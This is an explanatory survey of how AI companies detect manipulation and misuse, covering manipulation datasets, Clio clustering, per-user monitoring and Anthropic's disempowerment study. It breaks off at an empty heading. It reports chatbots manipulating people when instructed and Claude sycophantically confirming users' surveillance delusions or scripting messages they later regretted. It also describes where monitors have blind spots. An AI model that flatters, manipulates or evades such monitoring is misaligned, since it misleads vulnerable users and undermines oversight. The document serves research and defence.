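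Attribution is mainly a problem for outsiders, such as a regulator reading complaint transcripts or a browser extension that warns shoppers. A provider can read the operator's standing instructions, so it doesn't have to infer the operator's goal from the assistant's tone. Jiang and colleagues propose that platforms make operators register their commercial goals, so that attribution would only require looking up a record. Neither approach would work for an operator that downloads an open-source model and runs it on its own machines.

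### How far people agree

Researchers had been building collections of manipulative dialogue for some years before this study, and in most of them people had trouble agreeing on the labels. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) took 4,000 dialogues from film scripts and had three students label each one. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, wrongly flagged 312 of 899 harmless dialogues. The researchers noticed that it tended to mistake swearing and other rudeness for manipulation. On a test that mixed manipulative and harmless dialogues, its accuracy was 65.7% when it was given no examples, slightly worse than the roughly 69% it would have scored by calling every dialogue manipulative. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model reached 76.8%.

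Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had language models write 553 conversations between a chatbot and a customer or citizen for *ChatbotManip*. Human labellers found manipulation in 84% of the conversations where the prompt demanded it, 75% of those where the prompt asked the chatbot merely to be persuasive, and 10% of those where the chatbot was only meant to be helpful. Contro and colleagues conclude that models fall back on manipulation when they try to persuade. But the labellers may have counted any hard sell as manipulation, and their labels alone cannot settle which explanation is right. A small fine-tuned detector performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro given no examples, and the researchers considered neither reliable enough for overseeing real products.

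Two other collections used human conversations. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) had five students label dialogues from reality television. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to label, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. For *CLAIM* (2025), four researchers labelled courtroom dialogues after language models proved inadequate.

The table shows how closely human labellers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The studies used slightly different statistics, so small differences between rows mean little.

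| What people labelled | What they had to decide | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Companion apps' replies to a goodbye | Is there emotional manipulation? | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Replies from assistants with a sales goal | Does the reply push the goal? | 0.90 |
| Replies from assistants with a sales goal | Does it exploit what the customer disclosed? | 0.69 |
| Chatbot conversations written by models | Is the chatbot manipulative? | 0.61 |
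| Chatbot conversations written by models | Does it use a particular tactic? | 0.17 to 0.59 |
| Film dialogues | Is there manipulation? | 0.60 |
| Reality-television dialogues | Is there manipulation? | 0.43 |
| Courtroom dialogues | Which techniques does the speaker use? | 0.41 |

The top row comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which examined only what companion chatbots write when a user tries to leave. Labellers looked for a short list of tactics, such as pressing the user to respond or hinting at what they would miss by leaving. A narrow question about one moment in a conversation seems much easier to agree on than a general question about manipulation. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) used a similarly concrete question, whether the user had asked for the product recommendation. A provider that wants dependable flags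 could run several such checks instead of one general check, but it would miss any tactic it had not listed.

Some projects raise agreement among labellers by screening them first. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) kept only candidates who matched at least 85% of the labels on 100 dialogues from *MentalManip*. This favours people who share the earlier labellers' view of manipulation, whether or not that view is right.

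Scores on a scale are no easier to agree on than yes-or-no labels. In *CogManip* (2026), some people used the whole range from 0 to 120 when they rated 1,680 dialogues, while an AI judge gave most of them between 20 and 40. After the researchers adjusted for each person's rating habits, the correlation between the judge and the people was 0.459, where 1 is a perfect match. This shows that the judge and the people were responding to some of the same things, but the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones. *CogManip* nonetheless presents the correlation as strong support for the judge.

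### Manipulative wording and changed minds

A detector that labelled every reply correctly would still only count attempts at manipulation, and many attempts fail. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments on manipulation with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, or read one-sided information cards. For one group, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. For another, they also told it to use manipulative tactics.

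In the policy conversations, an LLM judge found at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. Yet the two versions changed people's minds about equally often. Among people who began on the opposite side, about 49% switched after talking to the manipulative version and 46% after talking to the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After reading the cards, 31% switched.

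The result was different for food supplements, where 55% switched with the manipulative version and 41% with the other. The researchers checked their judge and counted tactics only in policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the tactics caused that gap. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change of belief, while disparaging an outside group, or casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant, correlated with more. These correlations may not be causal, since a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

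The count of tactics is uncertain. The judge was 94.8% accurate on clear cases but only 57.3% accurate on hard ones, which were replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. When experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 and their agreement with laypeople was −0.046, slightly worse than chance. Akbulut and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that the judge is closer to the experts than laypeople are, but 0.15 is still very weak agreement.

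The researchers also repeated the policy conversations with language models playing the participants. The share of replies with manipulative tactics roughly doubled, to 64.5% when the model was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it was not. Simulated conversations may therefore give too high an estimate of how often a model manipulates real people.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether manipulation detectors can identify which conversations change beliefs. Their data set, PUPPET, covers 1,035 people who each asked GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some assistants had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user dependent on AI, and others had a hidden beneficial aim.

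GPT-4o then scored every conversation with prompts from earlier detection research. The scores had almost no relation to how far people's ratings moved, with correlations of −0.02 for the *MentalManip* prompt and 0.04 for the *CLAIM* prompt. The best of the nine measures, a general rating of persuasiveness, reached only 0.14. The prompts may still detect manipulation, since an honest conversation full of useful facts can also change someone's mind.

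Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the starting rating. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, far better than the results from the detection prompts. But on average the predictions were off by 14 to 17 points, and the ratings had moved by only about 16. Always predicting no change would have been nearly as accurate as the best model, GPT-4o, and slightly more accurate than the worst, Llama 3.1 70B. Adding people's personality scores and backgrounds did not consistently improve the predictions.

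A changed belief isn't necessarily a harm. An assistant might help someone by persuading them to protect their private data, and it can harm a customer by talking them into a bad purchase without changing their general opinions. Akbulut and colleagues argue that a failed attempt at manipulation still wrongs the person, because it is an attempt to bypass their judgment, so a provider has good reason to count attempts. To estimate the damage, the provider would also have to know what people believed beforehand, what they did afterwards and whether they came to regret it. Even PUPPET has no follow-up after the day of the conversation, and in ordinary use a provider doesn't have the before-and-after ratings that these experiments relied on.

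## How does grouping conversations reveal misuse nobody was looking for?

Someone has to tell a classifier or an LLM judge what to look for. A provider can write instructions for detecting insults, or sales pressure on people in debt, but not for detecting a kind of misuse it hasn't thought of. Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in December 2024, takes large numbers of conversations, groups similar ones together and gives each group a title. An analyst browsing the titles can notice something odd that they hadn't known to search for.

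### Seven conversations, step by step

Suppose a provider has only seven conversations to study. In practice, analysts use random samples of hundreds of thousands of conversations or more, and they sometimes narrow these to one subject before grouping them.

Clio first records several attributes of each conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. Ordinary code can count the turns, while a language model identifies the language and answers questions such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model answers in at most two English sentences and is instructed to leave out names and to assume neither good nor bad faith. For example, it summarizes a request for "40 phrases people type when they need an emergency plumber in Leeds" as a request to generate search keywords for a plumbing service.

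Clio then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. The model that does this was trained on over a billion pairs of texts to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The numbers work like coordinates on a map with 768 dimensions. The invented positions below use only two dimensions.

| Conversation | Summary of the request | Position |
|---|---|---|
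| A | Generate search keywords for a plumbing service | (8, 1) |
| B (in Spanish) | List search phrases for drain repair | (9, 2) |
| C | Suggest what people type online when a boiler bursts | (7, 3) |
| D | Explain how to fix a dripping tap | (6, 7) |
| E | Find the cause of a leak under a sink | (5, 8) |
| F | Write a birthday poem for an aunt | (1, 2) |
| G | Write a rhyming wedding toast | (2, 1) |

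To form groups, Clio uses k-means, a standard algorithm in which k is the number of groups. The algorithm places k centres on the map and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points and assigns the points again, until none of them changes group. Each round reduces, or at least does not increase, the total squared distance between the points and their centres:

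J = Σ ‖x − μ(x)‖²

Here x is the position of a conversation and μ(x) is the centre of its group.

With k = 3 and starting centres at A, C and F, each remaining conversation joins its nearest centre. B joins A, G joins F, and the repair questions D and E join C. The three centres then move to (8.5, 1.5), (6, 6) and (1.5, 1.5). C is now 2.1 units from the centre of A and B but 3.2 from the centre of its own group, so it moves to the group with A and B. No conversation changes group after that, and the final groups are search keywords (A, B, C), repairs (D, E) and verse (F, G). B is grouped with A and C even though its user wrote in Spanish.

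A more capable model reads a sample of each group's summaries, along with the most similar summaries from outside the group, and then names the group. The outside summaries help keep the name specific. From the group's summaries alone, the model might choose "Help with plumbing", but if the outside summaries are also about plumbing, it should choose something like "Generate search keywords for plumbing services". The model is also instructed to name harmful subjects plainly.

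A real run can produce thousands of groups, too many to read as a list, so Clio arranges them under broader headings. It embeds the group titles, collects similar ones into batches of about 40 and has a model propose headings for each batch. The model then merges duplicate headings, assigns every group to the one that fits best and renames the headings to match what they now contain. Clio repeats this until the top level is short enough to browse. The keyword group might end up under "Create marketing content".

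The analyst can explore the result as a tree or map and colour the groups by language, growth or how often safety classifiers flagged them. Three requests for plumbing keywords look like ordinary marketing. But if a group of 5,000 such conversations from 900 accounts appeared within a week, someone should probably look at the accounts.

This search is open-ended, but what the summaries describe still affects what it can find. Summaries of the user's request separate requests for plumbing keywords from requests for poems, while summaries of the user's prompting style might group people who paste in the same template, whatever they ask for.

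### How accurate is it, and what does it cost?

To test Clio on conversations with known subjects, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on 20 broad subjects, such as financial planning. Clio summarised and grouped the chats, then assigned each group to one of the 20 subjects. It put 94% of the chats under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language.

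Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 chats about worrying subjects, such as making illegal drugs. Anthropic attributes the drop partly to overlapping subjects and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the test chats worse.

These tests are better evidence that Clio can sort chats than that it can find misuse. Clio had the correct list of subjects for the final step, and the subjects averaged almost a thousand chats each, so none was rare. Claude also wrote the chats it then summarised, and real users' chats are less tidy. Without the list, Clio's own headings were mostly sensible, but it filed many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", which an analyst looking for propaganda could easily skip.

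Staff also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests but tended to keep any harmful one. In a separate check of 5,904 assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in a group clearly did not belong there.

Anthropic estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Having a small, cheap model read every conversation accounts for $45 of this, and naming and arranging the groups costs less than $4. The estimate assumes conversations of about 1,000 tokens, so longer ones would cost more, and it leaves out the analysts' time. Even so, a provider could afford to run the analysis often.

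### What changes when the purpose is enforcement

Anthropic uses Clio both to study how people use Claude and to find accounts that break its rules. In research runs, Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes groups whose descriptions contain private information. Most analysts see only the groups that remain.

For safety runs, Anthropic switches off both of these protections. A small number of authorised staff can then trace a group back to individual accounts and read conversations that may break the rules. A research run could leave out a ring of six accounts that an investigator may need to see.

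Safety runs also cover some traffic from developers who build on Claude, while the published research covers only the consumer service. Neither covers some customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic from keeping their data. Anthropic's published privacy tests apply to the protected research output, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes ways to extract private information even from that output.

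### The misuse that turned up

Anthropic says it found the network of search-engine spam accounts in late September 2024, after Clio grouped a large number of conversations in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. Each request looked harmless, so staff had to investigate the accounts to establish that they were coordinated.

In another large group of conversations, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to start sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic bans explicit content but does not usually close an account for a single violation. It closed these accounts because they were working together. A classifier for sexual content could have flagged every conversation without revealing that the accounts were connected.

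Clio also drew attention to several accounts with heavy suspicious traffic, which turned out to be reselling access to Claude. The volume seems to have helped reveal them, and a provider can detect that by counting messages per account. Grouping by meaning has a clearer advantage when people vary their wording. Several of these operations used formats that Anthropic believes simple text matching would have missed.

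The three cases show that grouping can find coordinated misuse, but not how reliably, because Anthropic does not report how many accounts it removed or how many suspicious groups turned out to be innocent. All three involved bulk use of the service, and none involved deceiving a particular victim, as in a romance scam.

Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio in a more targeted way. A model first picked out the conversations in a sample that related to US politics, voting or the election, "even if only loosely". Clio then grouped these conversations. Many groups were harmless, such as one in which people asked for explanations of the political system. When a group looked suspicious, staff often ran Clio again, read a limited number of conversations and removed accounts if they found violations.

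Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. The company's rules banned all such work at the time, even when it was honest, so these removals are weak evidence that Clio can find political manipulation.

Much of that activity would probably be allowed today. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced the blanket ban with rules against deception, disrupting democratic processes and targeting voters. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the version of the policy in force since 12 November 2026 also drops the ban on personalised vote targeting. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now focuses on fake personas, hidden sponsors and networks of websites that pose as independent sources to influence search engines and AI systems.

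The new rules are fairer to honest campaigners but harder to enforce by grouping conversations alone. A group's title can show that people are writing campaign leaflets, but seldom that the leaflets hide who paid for them.

Clio can also help when a provider releases something new and doesn't yet know how people will abuse it. After Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used it. Staff used the results to adjust safety measures and act against some accounts.

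### Using groups to check the classifiers

Grouping conversations can also expose mistakes in a provider's existing filters. Anthropic took 500,000 conversations from the two weeks around the US election and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each a concern score from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (needs immediate review). The researchers then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged.

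Across the groups, the two measures correlated at r = 0.71, so they shared about half of their variation. The groups where the measures disagreed were the most useful to investigate.

A group with a high concern score but few flags suggested that the classifiers were missing something. Anthropic discovered the missed translations of sexually explicit text this way. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a group titled "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content", and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These figures are not detection rates, because some of the conversations may have stayed within the rules. A missed flag also doesn't mean Claude produced the harmful text, since it may have refused.

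The opposite pattern, many flags but a low concern score, pointed to false alarms, including the CVs and Dungeons & Dragons statistics mentioned earlier. The classifiers also too often flagged programming questions about security or networking, and conversations about choosing a profile picture. A reviewer reading flagged conversations one at a time might dismiss each as a stray mistake, but grouping them shows that the classifier keeps making the same one.

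For this comparison, Anthropic treated the concern score as correct, although it is a language model's judgment. The evidence for the score is a check on 200 conversations, which the model's scores and human ratings put in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.84). But Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged half of those conversations, and such a mixture is probably easier to rank than the ordinary conversations that make up most of a provider's traffic.

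The comparison also misses mistakes that the model and the classifiers share. The scoring instructions list self-harm, threats of violence and illegal activities as examples of serious concern, but don't mention manipulation. A scammer's good-morning message to Carol would probably get a 1 from the model and no flag from the classifiers, so the two would agree and the group would look safe.

### Rare events and hidden intentions

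Grouping works best when misuse is common enough to form a group of its own. Suppose a scam ring produces 3,000 of the 100 million conversations a service handles in a month. A random sample of a million would contain about 30 of them. If groups average 100 conversations, the size Anthropic assumed in its cost estimate, those 30 could easily end up in a larger group of innocent ones, because k-means assigns every conversation to a group. A single request for help with a terrible crime is even less likely to stand out.

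For this reason, Anthropic keeps its values of k secret. Someone who knew them could work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. A provider can improve its chances of finding such activity by filtering the conversations first, as Anthropic did before the elections, but then it has to know roughly what it is looking for.

Intentions are harder to detect, because more data does not necessarily reveal them. Clio would summarize the request for a note to Carol as something like "write a warm morning message to a friend" and group it with thousands of sincere requests. Its summaries leave out names, and it groups conversations rather than users, so the fact that one man is writing to eleven women could be lost before the grouping starts. Someone who splits a scheme between Claude and another company's model would be even harder to find.

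Anthropic treated suspicious groups as leads, and in 2024 it did not let Clio's groups trigger penalties automatically. Automatic penalties would be risky even if the grouping were accurate. If 3% of the conversations in a group of 1,000 don't belong there, closing every account in the group could wrongly punish up to 30 people. Anthropic's rules now let it act earlier, though. Rijo points out that the company used to penalize users only for violations it had learned of, but may now warn, limit or suspend them on suspicion.

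### Reading one account at a time

Two months after the Clio paper, Anthropic published a method that studies each user separately. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click isn't enough to tell which, but thousands of clicks on advertisements might be.

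An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, so a model first summarizes each one in a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, then fit into a single prompt, and the model writes a report on what the user has been doing. The model also rates the potential harm and cites particular interactions so that a human reviewer can check its reasoning before taking action.

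Reviewers judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on whole users highly reliable but publish no error rates for them. Those rates matter more here because the reports bring users to reviewers' attention.

The method can also find harms that nobody listed. Its instructions describe known kinds of misuse and include a request to flag other clearly harmful behaviour. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the instructions did not specifically cover. Apart from the work of known safety testers, the worst behaviour it found in early use was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

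A report on the romance scammer could mention that he writes to eleven women and claims different jobs, details Clio would probably miss. But if he used a separate account for each woman, each report would describe one affectionate exchange. The provider would then need to compare accounts again, which is why Anthropic uses the two methods together.

Some operations spread their work over thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 each. One busy programmer could plausibly reach that number, so volume alone would not have made a typical account suspicious.

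### Similar systems at Google and OpenAI

Google has built systems that resemble Clio, but mainly to learn how people use AI while protecting their privacy. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that groups chatbot conversations and summarises the groups from keywords, with a mathematical limit on how much any single conversation can affect the result. That limit protects privacy, but it also makes the method poorly suited to finding a handful of abusers.

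Another Google system analyses how people use AI features that run on their own devices. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) presents it as a way for developers to find common uses and failures. A Google talk of the same title in June 2026 (Tandon, 2026) covered how language models interpret the data inside sealed computing environments.

OpenAI's closest counterpart, Private Safety Processing, is aimed at misuse, though OpenAI has not described it as a clustering tool. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published by OpenAI in August 2026, previews the system. It is for business customers whose prompts and replies OpenAI has promised not to keep. OpenAI's safety systems used to judge each of these customers' interactions separately, but the new system also looks for patterns across related interactions because some serious risks may only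 be visible there.

OpenAI's staff would receive a narrow safety signal without seeing the conversations, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic instead made business customers accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI's developer documentation now lists Private Safety Processing as an option, with customer-controlled storage. This arrangement seems better suited to finding a pattern within one customer's use than to finding a network of accounts spread across many customers, where Clio had its clearest successes.

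## How often do conversations carry a risk that the AI misleads or steers its user?

The spam networks and resellers that Anthropic found with Clio were misusing the service, but a chatbot can also mislead an honest user. For example, it might agree with a woman that her husband is deceiving her after hearing only her side, and she may be delighted with the answer.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for cases like this in about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from one week in December 2025. They defined three risks. Anthropic illustrates them with a user who is going through a rough patch in a relationship and asks whether their partner is manipulative:

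- **Reality distortion:** the user may come to believe something false. Claude confirms that the partner is manipulative without questioning the user's account.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user may adopt priorities that aren't their own. Claude tells them to put self-protection first, although they care more about talking things through.
- **Action distortion:** the user may act against their own values. Claude drafts a confrontational message, and the user sends it as written.

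Whether any harm follows depends on facts outside the transcript. The partner may really be manipulative, and the message may express exactly what the user had been struggling to put into words. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation is the kind that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. They compare it to the power a doctor has over a patient by controlling the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That power creates a risk even if the doctor never abuses it.

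### How the researchers rated the conversations

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. It also removed those in which the user had malicious intent, because the researchers didn't think an AI should empower people to do harm. This would exclude the man writing to Carol, even if he relied on Claude for every line. About 110,000 conversations remained, or 7% of the total.

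Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on every risk. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild reality distortion, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe. Opus also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it in daily life, and habit of treating it as an authority. It also described the behaviour in each conversation, and the researchers grouped and summarised the descriptions with Clio's method.

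To check the initial screen, the researchers ran it and the full rating on 5,000 conversations that users had sent in as feedback. The screen kept about 88% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any measure. Such misses probably make the published rates a little low, though the check compares one Claude model with another rather than with a person.

### What they found

| Share of conversations | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
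|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

At these rates, a service that handled 10 million conversations a day would have about 7,600 with severe potential for reality distortion and more than 30,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

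The risk was much higher in personal conversations. About 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, as did roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all traffic therefore understates the risk for someone who mostly asks about relationships.

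In the severe cases of reality distortion, Claude typically endorsed a story the user was already telling and rarely invented one. Some users said relatives or intelligence services were watching them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users then added to the story and came back for more confirmation. In action distortion, Claude most often wrote a complete script for the user. Some of these scripts were romantic messages with the emojis already chosen and an instruction to wait three or four hours before sending.

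Most of these users asked for the responses they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?" A detector built to find assistants pushing a sales goal would catch few of these conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over a long conversation.

### Could the severe cases be mistakes?

One reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of the announcement, *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, objected that the rate was so low that false positives alone might exceed it. The objection is a good one, because a rate of 0.076% gives only about 1,140 conversations with severe reality distortion in the whole sample. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the conversations that passed the screen, there would be about 1,100 false positives.

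The published check cannot rule this out. One person labelled 50 conversations on all seven measures, and Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time. It came within one level 96% of the time, but that looser score counts moderate and severe as a match, and the severe rates depend on telling them apart.

The classifier made some visible errors, such as flagging users who made Claude call *them* master when it was meant to count users who treated Claude as a master. Still, the surveillance stories and the claims to be a prophet are unlikely to all be misreadings. Sharma and colleagues present their figures as a broad picture rather than precise estimates, which seems right.

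A later study gives some support for this general scale. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined conversations from about 639,000 users in March and April and found roughly 38,000 in which someone wanted advice on what to do in their own life. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, meaning it flattered the user or agreed too readily. That is about one in 190 of all the conversations, close to the one in 210 with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion in December. However, the two studies measured different things, and both relied on Claude as the judge.

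The rate of sycophancy was 25% for relationship advice and 38% for spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic used these patterns to write practice conversations for training its next models. It then gave the new models the opening parts of real chats in which older ones had been sycophantic, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships. Other parts of the training had also changed, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the practice conversations.

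### The rise during 2025

To study the trend over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary conversations. They assessed them all by the same method. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

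The share rose partly because people were rating more conversations on personal subjects. But it also rose within those subjects, so a change of topic can't account for all of the increase. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before the sharpest increase, but the share rose gradually over several months, and a fault in a new model would more likely have shown up at once.

Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of feedback may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about broken code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the feedback. This change in the mix would produce an upward trend even if ordinary use had not changed, and the study cannot rule it out.

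### Why user ratings are a poor alarm

In the same feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average, which suggests that providers can't rely on misled users to complain.

Ratings fell below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but stayed above average when the user had apparently adopted a false belief. This is to be expected, since people usually stop holding a belief once they know it is false. An alarm triggered by low ratings might therefore catch a case where a user regretted sending a text message, but it would miss one where a user came to believe falsely that his family was spying on him.

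People choose whether to leave feedback, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, avoided both problems by randomly assigning about 400 participants to different versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. Participants either discussed policy questions or got feedback on emails they had written. In separate tests where a user kept pressing the model to change its answer, the version told to put accuracy first answered correctly 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the version told to agree with the user 8.7%.

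Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They rated the ordinary version and the most agreeable one similarly, even though accuracy fell from about 60% in the former to 9% in the latter. The tasks gave participants few chances to catch a factual error, but people who ask a chatbot for advice often have few chances too.

Ratings also matter because companies have used them to train models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They gave it up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how often the answer took over that judgment. This kind of training may not cause the problem, but it doesn't seem to correct it.

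### From a transcript to a person

Sharma and colleagues also searched the December conversations for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In about one conversation in 2,100, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In about one in 5,600, the user had done something inconsistent with their values. Some of these users had sent messages drafted by Claude and then wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

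The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound, because few people return to the same chat to report how things went. This reasoning is convincing for regret but less so for beliefs, because a user who writes "you've opened my eyes" may have held the same theory for years. Anthropic concedes in its guidance study that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

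Experiments also give reason for caution, because more manipulative tactics did not reliably change more minds in the trials by Akbulut and colleagues. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between their chatbot versions in how often people changed their opinions, but people who talked to the accurate version were more likely to become less confident than people who talked to the ordinary one. Perhaps an agreeable chatbot mainly leaves people as sure as they were before, which is almost impossible to see in a transcript.

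### Studies that follow users over time

A single conversation also doesn't show how much a person relies on a chatbot. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, pet names and dependence, and linked the results to individual users. Most people used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral way, and a small group of heavy users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional content.

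The researchers also ran a 28-day trial with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most reported more emotional dependence and less social contact. The researchers randomly assigned the version of ChatGPT and the kind of use, but not how long people used it, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

Rates also look higher when counted by user than by message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.03% of messages, but 0.15% of users in a given week, show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that signs this rare are hard to detect and that its estimates may change.

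Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat histories of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own or their families' account. A language model labeled all 391,562 messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Professions of romantic interest and claims that the chatbot was sentient were much more common in longer conversations. Because there was no comparison group, the study doesn't show how much of this also happens to people who come to no harm. *DelusionEval* (2026) turned transcripts from 18 such users into a test and found that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of delusional spirals.

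Other research is more reassuring. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified 72% of about 250,000 conversations as led by the human with the AI assisting, though some users gave up more control than seemed wise when the stakes were high. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily users in three countries, who consistently felt that AI gave them more control over their lives. But users can feel in control while being misled, just as they can give a thumbs up to a misleading answer. Anthropic's earlier study of emotional conversations found that users usually sounded more positive as a chat went on, but this evidence has the same weakness, since users would probably also sound more positive after an AI confirmed their grand theory.

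Studies of companion chatbots have reached different conclusions about longer-term effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being, through less contact with other people, among Character.AI users questioned twice over time. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. Three weeks may be too short for a chatbot to displace friends, and people assigned to a companion may differ from those who seek one out.

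## How do AI companies find influence operations and scams among their users?

When a user sets out to mislead other people, the provider may have a record of only the preparation, such as drafts and translations of messages that will appear elsewhere under a false name. This makes it different from a case where a chatbot misleads its own user, because the provider then has the whole exchange on record.

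These drafts can look ordinary, like the good-morning message to Carol. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, said in a talk the company published in June (OpenAI, 2026) that an ordinary voter and someone connected with Chinese law enforcement who runs a fake American account might ask ChatGPT for almost the same tweet about a candidate.

OpenAI and Anthropic employ investigators to work out who is requesting text and what happens to it afterwards. Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from the companies' own case reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations, which the company picked because they were notable rather than typical.

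### From a lead to a ban

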